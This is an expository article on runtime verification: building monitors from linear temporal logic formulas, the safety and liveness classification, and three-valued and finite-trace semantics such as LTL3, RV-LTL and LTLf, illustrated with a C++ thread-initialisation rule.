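# Synthesizing runtime monitors from temporal-logic specifications

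## What is a synthesized runtime monitor?

A runtime monitor is a procedure or automaton that reads the behaviour of a running system step by step and, after each step, gives a verdict on whether the run satisfies or violates a fixed property. A monitor is synthesized when an algorithm builds it from a formal statement of the property, rather than a person writing the checking code by hand. The study of such monitors is called runtime verification. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) presents it as a lightweight complement to the older techniques of theorem proving, model checking and testing. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) notes that engineers use it before deployment to find bugs and after deployment to guard reliability, safety and security.

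The property is usually a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which is propositional logic with added operators for time. *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) gives a procedure that turns any LTL formula into the smallest deterministic monitor for that formula. The monitor reports satisfaction or violation as early as possible.

### Traces and formulas

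A monitor receives a series of snapshots of the system. Each snapshot records which of a fixed list of yes-or-no statements, called atomic propositions, are true at that moment. For example, if the propositions are *spawn*, true when the program starts a thread, and *init*, true when initialisation has finished, the possible snapshots are {}, {spawn}, {init} and {spawn, init}. The sequence of snapshots from one run is a trace, and a finite initial part of it is a prefix. In automata theory, each snapshot is a letter and the trace is a word. If AP is the set of atomic propositions, the alphabet is 2^AP, the set of all subsets of AP.

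LTL formulas describe properties of infinite traces. They are built from the constant *true*, atomic propositions, negation (¬), disjunction (∨), and two temporal operators, X and U. Conjunction, implication and the remaining temporal operators are abbreviations. Whether a formula holds depends on the position i in the trace where it is evaluated, and a trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0.

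| Operator | Holds at position i when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ holds at position i+1 | X init: initialisation has finished at the next step |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at some position k ≥ i | F init: initialisation finishes sooner or later |
| G φ (always) | φ holds at every position k ≥ i | G ¬deadlock: no deadlock ever occurs |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some k ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i to k−1 | waiting U grant: a process waits until it gets a grant, and the grant does come |
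| φ R ψ (release) | ψ holds from i up to and including the first position where φ holds, or forever if φ never holds | key R locked: the door stays locked up to and including the moment of the key, and forever if no key comes |

F φ is short for *true* U φ, G φ for ¬F ¬φ, and φ R ψ for ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). "Future" includes the present throughout, so F φ holds if φ holds now.

Most useful specifications nest these operators. G (request → F grant) means that a grant follows every request, at once or later. The order of nesting matters. G F p means that p holds infinitely often, while F G p means that p always holds from some point on. If p means that a light is on, a light that blinks forever satisfies G F p but not F G p.

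### The running example

Bauer and colleagues take a small case from C++ practice. A C++ program initialises its static objects before it enters its main function, but the language does not fix the order in which it does so. If one of those objects starts a thread early, the thread may reach for a lock that does not exist yet. Programmers know this as the static initialisation order fiasco, and it gets worse in large applications that combine several independent frameworks. The rule that would prevent it is that no thread may start before initialisation has finished. In LTL:

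¬spawn U init

In the trace {}, {}, {init}, {spawn}, ..., *init* holds at position 2 and *spawn* is false at positions 0 and 1, so the formula holds however many threads start afterwards. The trace {}, {spawn}, {init}, ... violates the formula, which requires *spawn* to be false at every position before some occurrence of *init*. Since *spawn* is true at position 1 and *init* has not yet occurred, nothing after the second snapshot can make the formula hold.

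A monitor for this formula should therefore report a violation at the first snapshot that contains *spawn* without *init*, if *init* has not already occurred. If *init* comes first, the monitor should immediately report that the run satisfies the property, and it can then stop. As long as neither has happened, the observations are inconclusive, so a monitor needs a third verdict besides true and false. If both propositions first become true in the same snapshot, the run passes, because by the definition of U the formula restricts *spawn* only at positions strictly before *init*.

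The formula is slightly stronger than the English sentence because the until operator requires *init* to occur. A program that hangs during start-up and never starts a thread satisfies the sentence, but its infinite trace violates ¬spawn U init. The formula init R (¬spawn ∨ init) expresses the weaker reading, which allows the hang. The monitor gives the same reports at the same times for either formula, because an observer cannot tell a hung start-up from a slow one at any finite point in the trace.

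### Finite automata and Büchi automata

Most monitors are based on finite automata. A finite automaton consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, one or more initial states, a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and letter, and a set of accepting states. It reads a finite word letter by letter and accepts the word if at least one possible run ends in an accepting state. A deterministic automaton has one initial state and exactly one next state for each state and letter, while a nondeterministic automaton may have several next states or none. On finite words, both kinds recognize the same languages, because a deterministic automaton can simulate a nondeterministic one by tracking the set of all states the nondeterministic one could currently be in. Simulating n states this way may require as many as 2^n sets.

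An infinite word has no last letter, so acceptance needs another definition. A Büchi automaton has the same ingredients as a finite automaton but accepts an infinite word if some run on it passes through accepting states infinitely often. For example, suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, of which only B is accepting, and moves to B whenever it reads a snapshot with p and to A whenever it reads one without p. It accepts the finite words whose last snapshot contains p if we treat it as a finite automaton, and exactly the infinite traces that satisfy G F p if we treat it as a Büchi automaton. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it.

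Unlike finite automata, Büchi automata do not always have a deterministic equivalent, which matters for monitor construction. The usual example is the property "p occurs only finitely often", written F G ¬p in LTL. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the traces that satisfy this property. If it reads only snapshots without p, it must reach an accepting state after finitely many of them, since an endless run of such snapshots satisfies the property. If it then reads one snapshot with p, followed again by snapshots without p, it must reach an accepting state again for the same reason. Repeating this forever yields a trace with infinitely many p's on which the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often, so it accepts a trace it should reject.

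A monitor is a finite automaton in which every state outputs a verdict on the prefix read so far. Monitors can be very small. Spot, a software library for translating LTL formulas into automata, produces a monitor with two states for the rule that yellow never directly follows red. The monitor is in one state if the latest snapshot contains red, and in the other state otherwise. The red state has no transition for a snapshot that contains yellow, so a run that gets stuck there has broken the rule.

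### One observed run against all possible runs

Runtime verification grew out of model checking, which also translates a temporal formula into an automaton. A model checker determines whether every run of a model of the system satisfies the formula, while a monitor checks only the run it observes. Formally, model checking is an inclusion problem, which is to decide whether one set of words lies inside another, and monitoring is a membership problem, which is to decide whether a single word belongs to a set. Leucker and Schallhart compare the complexity of the two problems for nondeterministic finite automata. Membership is NLOGSPACE-complete, which means that a nondeterministic procedure needs memory only logarithmic in the size of the input. Inclusion is PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

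In practice, it matters at least as much that model checking needs a model and monitoring does not. A model checker must explore the states of the system, and their number tends to explode as the system grows. A monitor needs only the observed snapshots, so it works on a black box, such as library code without source or a program whose behaviour depends on an environment that nobody has described precisely. It also checks the real implementation, which may differ from the verified model. The two techniques combine well because a proof about a model often rests on assumptions about the environment, which a monitor can check while the system runs.

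A monitor covers fewer runs than a model checker does. A model checker that finishes without finding a fault has ruled out the fault in every run of the model, including runs that no one will ever see. A monitor checks only the run it observes, and only up to the present, so a year without a reported violation does not rule out one tomorrow. Bounded model checking, a variant that examines runs up to a fixed length, can draw conclusions about infinite runs from finite ones, because a finite-state system that returns to an earlier state can repeat the same loop forever. A monitor cannot use this reasoning. Bauer and colleagues point out that a snapshot shows only a few variables of interest, so two identical snapshots may come from different states of the system, and the loop may not exist.

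Testing is closer to monitoring, since both examine only some of a system's runs. In the simplest kind of test, the engineer fixes an input and an expected output, then compares the actual output with the expected one. In oracle-based testing, only the inputs are fixed, and a separate component, the oracle, observes the system and judges its behaviour. Such an oracle is essentially a monitor. Testers usually write the oracle directly and put their effort into choosing inputs that exercise the system well, while runtime verification generates the checker from a specification and uses whatever inputs the system receives. Leucker and Schallhart describe leaving the monitor in the finished product as "testing forever".

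### Watching and intervening

A monitor can work online, alongside the running system, or offline, on recorded traces. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, in *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques*, describe the offline case as post-mortem observation, for instance from log files. An offline monitor for the thread rule could explain last night's crash, and it can read the log repeatedly and in any direction. An online monitor gets each snapshot once and should not have to store the whole history, because it shares time and memory with the system it watches. The effort of building the monitor matters much less, because it is built once, in advance.

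Only an online monitor makes a response possible. A monitor by itself only detects violations, though many tools let the user attach recovery code that runs after one. This is enough for some properties, but for others the damage has already happened by the time the monitor gives its verdict. A shield prevents the violation by restricting or replacing the system's outputs, so it needs control over them, while a monitor only needs to observe them. In the thread example, a monitor would raise an alarm when a thread starts too early, whereas a shield would hold the thread back until initialisation had finished.

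### Why generate the monitor?

A checker for ¬spawn U init takes only a few lines to write, but it can still be wrong. For example, if the programmer keeps a flag for finished initialisation and tests for *spawn* before updating the flag, the checker raises a false alarm whenever *spawn* and *init* become true in the same snapshot. Formulas with several nested operators have more such cases, and each handwritten monitor needs its own argument that it handles all of them.

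Synthesis replaces these arguments with a single proof. Bauer and colleagues prove that for every LTL formula and every finite trace, the generated monitor outputs the verdict that their semantics assigns to the formula on that trace. Because the theorem covers every formula, an engineer who changes the specification can run the generator again without having to prove the new monitor correct.

The theorem does not guarantee that the formula expresses what the engineer meant, and the hung start-up above shows how easily the two can differ. It also assumes that the code reporting *spawn* and *init* does so correctly and in the right order. Finally, it covers only the construction on paper, so a bug in the program that implements the construction can still produce a wrong monitor, although one can fix such a bug in one place.

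### Origins

Temporal logic entered computer science as a tool for proofs. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, observed that the classical notion of correctness fitted programs that take an input, compute and stop, but ignored operating systems and real-time programs, which normally don't halt. For such programs he singled out invariance, which means that something holds throughout a run, and eventuality, which means that one situation is guaranteed to follow another, such as a grant after a request. His formal system had two temporal operators, F and G. He also showed that an algorithm can decide whether an eventuality holds in a finite-state system by searching its state graph.

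The first monitor generators appeared more than twenty years later, around the workshop on runtime verification that started in 2001. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu were building PathExplorer, a tool that inserts reporting code into a program and checks the resulting events against temporal formulas. They looked at executions because proofs and model checking did not scale to full-sized systems without substantial effort to abstract the system to a smaller model first. In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, Havelund and Rosu (2002) presented an algorithm that generates a program to check a given formula. The program's running time grows linearly with the length of the trace, and its memory use stays constant.

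Havelund and Rosu used formulas with past-time operators, which refer to what has happened so far, so they could compute a formula's truth at each step from the current snapshot and the previous step's results. Pnueli's F and G refer to the rest of a run that never ends, but a monitor has only a prefix of that run.

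## What can the beginning of a run prove?

In the thread example, the prefix {}, {spawn} is enough to decide the formula ¬spawn U init, but {}, {} is not. To tell such prefixes apart for every formula, it helps to treat a property as the set of infinite traces that have it, regardless of syntax. An LTL formula then stands for the set of traces that satisfy it. We can include a run that halts by repeating its last state forever.

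### Good and bad prefixes

Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a bad prefix for a property P as a finite trace whose every infinite continuation violates P, and a good prefix as one whose every infinite continuation satisfies P. Every finite extension of a bad prefix is also bad. Each bad prefix therefore begins with a shortest one, the minimal bad prefix, and a monitor that raises its alarm as early as possible does so at the end of it. For ¬spawn U init, a minimal bad prefix ends with the first *spawn* if *init* has not occurred by then, and a minimal good prefix ends with the first *init* if no *spawn* came before it.

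"Every y" covers all conceivable continuations, including those that the running system could never produce, so the verdict holds even for a black box. However, a system may be certain to violate its specification while its prefix is still not bad. If initialisation has deadlocked, *init* will never come, but the prefix is not bad because some conceivable continuation still contains *init*.

A prefix can also be good before the event the property is about has occurred. Kupferman and Vardi give an example over the letters 1, ..., n and &. The property requires that an & occurs, and that the letter right after the first & is either another & or a letter that appeared earlier. With n = 2, the prefix 1, 2, & is already good, because any next letter will qualify. Similarly, a single snapshot without p is already a bad prefix for G (p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), but only because q cannot be both true and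 false at the next step. Such a prefix is not "informative" in Kupferman and Vardi's sense, because it does not show the whole reason for the violation.

### Safety, co-safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider credit Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on multiprocess programs with the distinction between safety and liveness. Informally, safety means that some "bad thing" does not happen, and liveness means that some "good thing" eventually does. The distinction was useful because the two kinds of property need different proofs. To prove safety, one shows that an invariant holds at every step. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot do so forever.

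Formally, P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a bad prefix, so every violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing that happens later can repair it. Mutual exclusion (two processes never work in the same critical section at once) and first-come-first-served are safety properties.

P is a co-safety property if every trace in P has a good prefix. The complement of a safety property is a co-safety property, and its good prefixes are the bad prefixes of the safety property.

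P is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation in P, which means that P has no bad prefix. Termination is an example, and so is freedom from starvation, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often rather than just once.

Alpern and Schneider argue that no definition of liveness could be broader than this. If some finite trace had no continuation that satisfied the property, that trace would be a bad thing that the property forbids, and the property would be partly a safety property. One narrower definition demands a single continuation that works for all finite traces. They reject it because of the property "if A holds at the start, then B eventually holds forever, and otherwise B eventually stays false forever". Some good thing has to happen in either case, but no single continuation works for both. They concede that nobody can prove a definition of liveness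 correct, since "good thing" has no exact meaning.

| Formula | Bad prefixes | Good prefixes | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | any with a snapshot that lacks p | none, since p can always fail later | safety |
| F q | none, since q can always come later | any with a snapshot that contains q | co-safety and liveness |
| X p | those whose second snapshot lacks p | those whose second snapshot contains p | safety and co-safety |
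| p U q | those in which a snapshot with neither p nor q precedes every q | those that reach q with p true at every earlier step | co-safety only |
| G F p | none, since p can still recur forever | none, since p can still stop for good | liveness only |

The formula p U q is not a safety property. A trace in which p holds forever and q never does violates it, but any finite prefix of that trace could still have been followed by q. A monitor can never reach a verdict on G F p, because after any prefix the run could still satisfy or violate the formula, however long the monitor waits. Bauer and colleagues call such prefixes "ugly".

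The classes overlap, as F q shows. But the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the trivial one, which contains all traces. Every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, and a liveness property has no bad prefixes, so no trace can violate a property that is both.

### Splitting a property in two

Alpern and Schneider's main theorem is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and their proof constructs both.

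For any property P, let S be the set of traces that have no bad prefix for P. S contains P, because a trace in P cannot begin with a prefix that has no continuation in P. S is also a safety property, because any trace outside S begins with a bad prefix, and every continuation of that prefix is outside S too. No smaller safety property contains P.

Now let L be the set of all traces except those that are in S but not in P. L is a liveness property because every finite trace x has a continuation in L. If x has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, x is a bad prefix for P, so all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L. The intersection of S and L is S without the traces that are not in P, which is P.

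For p U q, the set S contains the traces that satisfy the formula and also those in which p holds forever and q never comes. This weaker property has its own operator, weak until: p W q is short for (p U q) ∨ G p. The liveness half has to exclude the traces in which p holds forever without q, and the simplest formula that does so is F q. Thus

p U q = (p W q) ∧ F q.

The set L from the proof is larger than F q, since it also contains every trace in which p fails at some point. Intersecting either set with p W q gives the same result, so the liveness part is not unique.

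In the thread example, the safety half is ¬spawn W init, the weaker rule that allows a hung start-up. The liveness half is F init. A property P and its safety half S always have the same bad prefixes, so every violation a monitor can report is a violation of S.

It would be a mistake, however, to monitor the conjuncts of a specification one by one and ignore those that are liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider also prove that, as soon as there are at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. G p, for instance, is equivalent to

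(G p ∨ F G r) ∧ (G p ∨ F G ¬r),

because r cannot end up true forever and false forever in the same trace. Neither conjunct has a bad prefix, yet their conjunction has one as soon as p fails. The mathematician Plotkin, whose topological ideas the paper builds on, disliked the definition of liveness for this very reason. For a monitor, the remedy is to build it from the whole conjunction.

### The distance between traces

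Plotkin's idea was to treat traces as points in a space. Two traces that first differ at step n, counting from 0, have distance 2^(−n), so traces that agree for a long time are close together. The traces at distance less than 2^(−n) from a trace t are exactly those that share its first n+1 snapshots. A small neighbourhood of t therefore consists of all continuations of one prefix.

In this space the safety properties are the closed sets, which contain all their limits. The formula p U q does not define a closed set. For every n, the trace that begins with n snapshots {p}, followed by {q} and then by empty snapshots forever, satisfies p U q. This trace is at distance 2^(−n) from the trace {p}, {p}, {p}, ..., which is therefore the limit as n grows, but which violates the formula. Adding all such limits to p U q gives p W q, so the safety half of a property is its closure.

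Co-safety properties are the open sets, since the traces that extend a good prefix form a neighbourhood inside the property. Liveness properties are the dense sets, which have members arbitrarily close to every point, because every finite prefix can be extended to a trace in the property. The decomposition theorem then follows from the fact that any set in a topological space is the intersection of a closed set and a dense set.

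In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) prove Alpern and Schneider's theorem in a different way and check the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that verifies each inference mechanically. They start from definitive prefixes, which for finite traces are the same as good prefixes. The traces of P that have a good prefix form its "guarantee kernel", the largest co-safety property inside P. The rest of P has no good prefix, because any such prefix would also be good for P, and its continuations would then belong to the kernel. So every property is the union of a co-safety property and a property without good prefixes. Applying this to the complement of P and then taking complements again gives the theorem. The original proof takes only a few lines, so the main gain is a library of checked definitions that others can build on, rather than greater certainty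 about the theorem.

### Recognising safety from the formula

The definitions so far refer to sets of infinite traces, which nobody can inspect one by one, but a formula's syntax is often enough to tell whether it expresses a safety or co-safety property. The test uses negation normal form, in which negation applies only to atomic propositions. For example, ¬(p U q) becomes ¬p R ¬q. A formula in this form expresses a safety property if its only temporal operators are X and R, and a co-safety property if they are X and U. G counts as R, because G φ is *false* R φ, and F counts as U.

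The reason is that X and R never create an obligation that a trace can postpone forever. An atomic proposition or its negation depends on one snapshot. If φ and ψ are safety properties and a trace violates both, the longer of the two bad prefixes is bad for φ ∨ ψ. A bad prefix for either one is bad for φ ∧ ψ, and X shifts a bad prefix by one step. The formula φ R ψ requires, for every k, that ψ holds at step k or φ holds at some earlier step. Each requirement is a finite disjunction of safety properties, and a trace that violates φ R ψ violates at least one requirement.

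A formula can fail the test and still express a safety property. For example, (p U q) ∨ G p, which means p W q, fails because it contains U, but the equivalent formula q R (p ∨ q) passes. Every safety property that LTL can express has a formula in the fragment with X and R. Chang, Manna and Pnueli sketched a proof of this in 1992, but *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) still listed the question as open. *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (2021) treated the answer as known, and *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages* (2022), by Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, gave a compact, self-contained proof.

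Both proofs start from another normal form, G α, where α refers only to the present and the past. For the thread rule, α is the condition that if *spawn* holds now, *init* holds now or held earlier. Havelund and Rosu's past-time monitors check conditions of this kind at every step, so past-time operators are enough for them to check every safety property that LTL can express.

### Putting a deadline on "eventually"

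The rule G (request → F grant) is a liveness property, so a monitor cannot report a violation however long a request has waited. A deadline changes this. If the grant must follow within two steps, the rule becomes

G (request → (grant ∨ X grant ∨ X X grant)).

This formula contains no U in negation normal form, so it is a safety property. A prefix is bad as soon as it contains a snapshot with a request and there is no grant in that snapshot or the next two. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi write F≤k θ for "θ holds within k steps" in *From Liveness to Promptness*, which abbreviates the same kind of nested X operators.

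The bounded rule is stronger than the original, and for some acceptable runs no k is large enough. If the first request waits one step, the second two steps and so on, every request is granted, but for any k some request waits longer than k steps. Somebody also has to choose k. The right value may depend on a system that has not been built yet, or it may change when the system changes. A large k can also make the automaton for the formula very large.

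A finite-state system can satisfy an eventuality even though no single bound on the wait holds for all its runs. Kupferman and colleagues describe such a system with three states. In the first, q holds, and at each step the system either stays there or moves to the second. In the second, q is false for one step. In the third, q holds forever. Every run satisfies F G q, but a run that stays in the first state for k steps exceeds the bound k. They therefore add a "prompt eventually" operator to LTL, which requires that a bound exists but does not specify it. A single monitor cannot check this requirement, because the same bound must hold for all runs of the system, and any finite wait the monitor observes is compatible with a larger bound.

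How much is lost in practice by adding a deadline depends on what the engineer meant. Kupferman and colleagues observe that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some bound", and for those designers the deadline only makes the intention explicit.

Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes the safety-like behaviour of bounded response to the fact that time keeps advancing. For deadlines counted in steps, the corresponding assumption is that snapshots keep arriving. If a server freezes and stops reporting, the third snapshot never arrives, so the monitor never detects a bad prefix. Deadlines in seconds need a logic with clocks.

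If snapshots do keep arriving, a deadline lets a monitor catch the hung start-up. With F≤100 init in place of F init, the monitor reports a violation at step 100 if *init* has not occurred. It also reports a violation for a healthy start-up that would have finished at step 101.

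## What does a formula mean on an unfinished trace?

Suppose a monitor has received the trace {r}, {a}, {r}, where r is a request and a is an answer, and the rule is G (r → F a). If the system has shut down, the second request never got an answer, so the run broke the rule. If the system is still running, the answer may come with the next snapshot. The observations are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on whether the run has ended or the monitor has observed only part of it.

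### When the run has ended

LTLf uses the formulas of LTL but evaluates them on a completed trace with positions 0 to n−1. Propositions and Boolean connectives work as in LTL. For φ U ψ, the position where ψ holds must lie inside the trace. F φ therefore means that φ holds at some position from the current one to the last, and G φ means that it holds at every such position.

The next operator needs more care, because the last position has no successor. LTLf has two versions of it:

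- X φ (strong next) holds at position i if i < n−1 and φ holds at i+1.
- X_w φ (weak next) holds at position i if i = n−1 or φ holds at i+1.

On infinite traces the two coincide. On finite traces, the negation of X φ is X_w ¬φ and not X ¬φ, since X φ and X ¬φ are both false at the last position. Both versions are necessary to unfold the other operators step by step:

F φ = φ ∨ X F φ  and  G φ = φ ∧ X_w G φ.

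If the second equation used a strong next, no finite trace could satisfy G φ, because the last position has no successor. If the first used a weak next, every finite trace would satisfy F φ, even if φ never held, because a weak next is always true at the last position.

De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that some familiar formulas change their meaning on finite traces. G F a requires that, from every position, a holds there or later. Nothing comes after the last position, so a must hold there, and this also satisfies the requirement at every earlier position. F G a is equivalent to the same condition. G F a and G F ¬a together are therefore unsatisfiable in LTLf, although a light that blinks forever satisfies both in ordinary LTL. G (r → F a) keeps a useful meaning because it requires every request to be answered before the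 run ends.

Extending a halted run by repeating its last state forever gives G F a the same meaning as it has in LTLf. The two differ on the next operator. At the last position, X a is false in LTLf, but in the extended trace it is true if a holds in the last state.

De Giacomo and Vardi also translate LTLf into ordinary LTL. They add a proposition, here called *running*, that is true throughout the run and false forever afterwards. X φ becomes X (running ∧ φ), and φ U ψ becomes φ U (running ∧ ψ), with the same translation applied inside φ and ψ. An algorithm that decides whether LTL formulas are satisfiable can therefore also decide this for LTLf formulas.

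### When only the observation has ended

LTL3 treats the observed trace as the prefix of an infinite one. Bauer and colleagues define the verdict on a formula as true after a good prefix, false after a bad one and inconclusive after any other. Formulas that are equivalent on infinite traces always get the same verdict in LTL3, but can get different ones in LTLf. For example, X *true* is false in LTLf after a single snapshot, but true in LTL3, because an infinite trace always has another snapshot.

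LTL3 is always inconclusive on G (r → F a). The formula is a liveness property, so it has no bad prefixes, and it has no good prefixes because a later request may go unanswered. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) introduced RV-LTL in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* to give more informative verdicts on such formulas. RV-LTL keeps LTL3's true and false verdicts. Where LTL3 is inconclusive, RV-LTL evaluates the formula as if the run had ended, using the finite-trace reading above, and returns "currently satisfied" if the formula holds on the trace so far and "currently violated" if it does not.

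The verdicts on G (r → F a) as the trace grows are:

| Trace so far | LTLf | LTL3 | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| {r} | false | inconclusive | currently violated |
| {r}, {a} | true | inconclusive | currently satisfied |
| {r}, {a}, {r} | false | inconclusive | currently violated |

RV-LTL changes its verdict as LTLf does, but marks the verdict as provisional. For this formula, "currently violated" means a request has not yet been answered.

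The fourth verdict adds nothing for G p and F q, because an undecided G p is always currently satisfied and an undecided F q is always currently violated. The formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p needs both provisional verdicts. After {p} it is currently satisfied, because p has held throughout. After {p}, {q} it is currently violated, because G p is permanently violated and r has not yet occurred.

The provisional verdict depends on how the engineer writes the formula, and not only on the property. X p and X_w p express the same safety property on infinite traces, but after one snapshot X p is currently violated, because the trace has no second position, while X_w p is currently satisfied. Amjad and colleagues' statement that an undecided safety property can only be currently satisfied therefore fails for formulas with a strong next, such as X p.

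The provisional verdict can also depend on when the observer looks. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a flashing light and the formula G F on. The light is behaving correctly, but RV-LTL gives "currently satisfied" after each snapshot in which the light is on and "currently violated" after each one in which it is off. For this reason, they call the combination of LTL3 with a logic for completed traces ad hoc. The verdict is more reliable as a statement about what would follow if the run stopped now than as a forecast, although Bauer and colleagues' names for the provisional verdicts, "presumably true" and "presumably false", suggest a forecast. For example, a busy server that answers every request may have some request pending most of the time, and "presumably false" would be a poor forecast for it.

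### The case against two verdicts

Bauer and colleagues argue that two truth values are misleading in runtime verification, and the thread rule ¬spawn U init shows how. Read in LTLf, the formula is false after the first snapshot of a normal start-up, because *init* has not happened yet, and it is also false after a thread has started too early. The first "false" will change to "true" when initialisation finishes, while the second is final, but a two-valued monitor reports both the same way. The weaker formula init R (¬spawn ∨ init) has the same problem with "true", which may mean that the rule is safely satisfied or only that nobody has broken it yet.

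A monitor that reports only final violations needs just two outputs, alarm and no alarm. But Bauer and colleagues argue that in testing it is equally important to know whether a property is settled or could still be violated.

They derive four requirements from the argument for any reading of LTL used in runtime verification, and two of these concern the future. *Impartiality* means that the verdict must not be true or false while some continuation would lead to the opposite result. *Anticipation* means that the verdict must be final as soon as all continuations lead to the same result. No two-valued logic can be impartial, because X p must be either true or false after one snapshot, and the next snapshot may prove that verdict wrong. LTLf also fails anticipation, since X *true* evaluates to false after one snapshot.

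The remaining requirements preserve rules of ordinary LTL. If X φ is true, there must be a next state that satisfies φ, unless φ is a tautology. A formula and its negation must get opposite verdicts. LTL3 breaks only the negation rule, because when φ is inconclusive, ¬φ is too. RV-LTL meets all four requirements.

Impartiality and anticipation are well justified whenever the run continues, because together they ensure that a monitor never retracts a final verdict and never gives one late. The demand that φ and ¬φ always get different verdicts is less convincing. A prefix that provides no evidence about G F on provides none about its negation either, and requiring different verdicts produces the flickering verdict on the flashing light. Amjad and colleagues describe "inconclusive" as the absence of a truth value rather than a third truth value, and on that view negation has no value to reverse.

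An older approach keeps two truth values but uses more than one reading. In *Reasoning with temporal logic on truncated paths*, Eisner, Fisman and colleagues consider finite paths that may or may not be complete, which arise in simulation and when hardware resets. In the strong view, a formula holds only if the trace already provides the evidence for it, so G q never holds on a finite trace. In the weak view, a formula holds unless the trace already provides evidence against it, so F p always holds. The neutral view is the ordinary finite-trace reading. Beyond the end of the trace, every formula holds in the weak view, even *false*, and no formula holds in the strong view, not even *true*. Negation switches between the strong and weak views.

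After every prefix, G (r → F a) is true under the weak view and false under the strong view. This disagreement corresponds to the inconclusive verdict in LTL3, but the correspondence is not exact. After one snapshot, the two views also disagree on X p ∨ X ¬p, although every infinite continuation satisfies it. *Temporal reasoning on incomplete paths* (Fisman and Kugler, 2018) extended the approach from truncated paths to paths with breaks between their segments.

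### Runs that end and runs that do not

LTLf suits processes that terminate. De Giacomo and Vardi mention planning, where a formula constrains a finite sequence of actions, and business processes. An insurance claim eventually closes, and by then the rule that every query gets a reply has been either kept or broken.

A monitor also needs provisional verdicts while the claim is still open. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts: permanently satisfied, currently satisfied, currently violated and permanently violated. These resemble the verdicts of RV-LTL but are based on finite continuations, whereas the original RV-LTL uses infinite ones. With finite continuations, the formula G F a ∧ G F ¬a is permanently violated from the first snapshot, since no finite trace satisfies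 it. In the original RV-LTL, it remains "currently violated" after every snapshot, even for a light that blinks forever and so satisfies it.

LTL3 and RV-LTL are the natural choices for operating systems, controllers and other reactive systems that run indefinitely. LTL3 is enough if the monitor should report only final results. RV-LTL is useful if an operator also wants to see open obligations. Neither can give a final result for G (r → F a). *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) uses a robust semantics to address the many formulas that LTL3 leaves undecided on every prefix.

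Both logics assume that another snapshot will always follow. Using them for a process that may stop can produce a wrong final verdict. For example, X p ∨ X ¬p is true in LTL3 after one snapshot, but if the run ends there, the formula is false in LTLf.

An engineer can also use a model of the system to narrow the set of continuations. Leucker's *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification* describes a predictive semantics that considers only continuations the model allows. The model must include every run of the real program, though it may include others. If the model reflects the deadlocked start-up, the monitor can report at once that ¬spawn U init is false. The monitor gives a fourth verdict when the model does not allow the observed trace, which means that the model is wrong.

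### Can verdicts be computed from subformulas?

In LTLf, the truth values of φ and ψ at a position determine the truth value of φ ∨ ψ there. A semantics is called compositional, or inductive, if the meaning of every formula depends only on the meanings of its parts. The semantics of LTL3 is not compositional.

Before the first snapshot arrives, F a is inconclusive, since a may or may not occur, and so is F ¬a. But the disjunction F a ∨ F ¬a is already true, because the first snapshot will either contain a or lack it. The two parts of F b ∨ F ¬c are also inconclusive, but here the disjunction is inconclusive too, because it fails if every snapshot contains c and none contains b. No rule can therefore compute the verdict on a disjunction from the verdicts on its parts alone, since two inconclusive verdicts would have to give "true" in the first case and "inconclusive" in the second.

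In this example, the first snapshot removes the problem by making one of the two parts true. The problem is permanent for G F a ∨ F G ¬a. This disjunction is true from the start, because a either occurs infinitely often or eventually stops occurring, but both parts remain inconclusive on every prefix.

Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL3 cannot have an inductive semantics. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) published a reply, which Amjad and colleagues developed further in 2026. They accept that a formula's verdict cannot be computed from the verdicts of its parts, but they define a formula's meaning as two sets of traces rather than a verdict on each prefix. The true-set contains the formula's good prefixes and the infinite traces that satisfy it, and the false-set contains its bad prefixes and the infinite traces that violate it.

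These sets can be built up from the parts of the formula:

- For ¬φ, the two sets of φ change places.
- For φ ∧ ψ, the true-set is the intersection of the true-sets of φ and ψ.
- For φ ∨ ψ, the true-set is the union of their true-sets, plus every prefix whose infinite continuations all lie in that union.
- For X φ, the true-set contains the traces that are in the true-set of φ once their first snapshot is removed.

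For φ U ψ, X₀ is the true-set of ψ, and Xₖ₊₁ is the set of traces in the true-set of φ whose remainder after the first snapshot is in Xₖ. Combining all the sets Xₖ in the same way as for a disjunction gives the true-set of φ U ψ.

The extra step for disjunction makes the example, F a ∨ F ¬a, true before the first snapshot. The true-set of F a contains the traces in which a holds in at least one snapshot, and the true-set of F ¬a contains those in which a fails in at least one. Every non-empty trace is in at least one of these sets, but the empty trace is in neither. The extra step adds the empty trace because all its infinite continuations are in the union. It does not add the empty trace for F b ∨ F ¬c, because that union omits the infinite traces in which c always holds and b never does.

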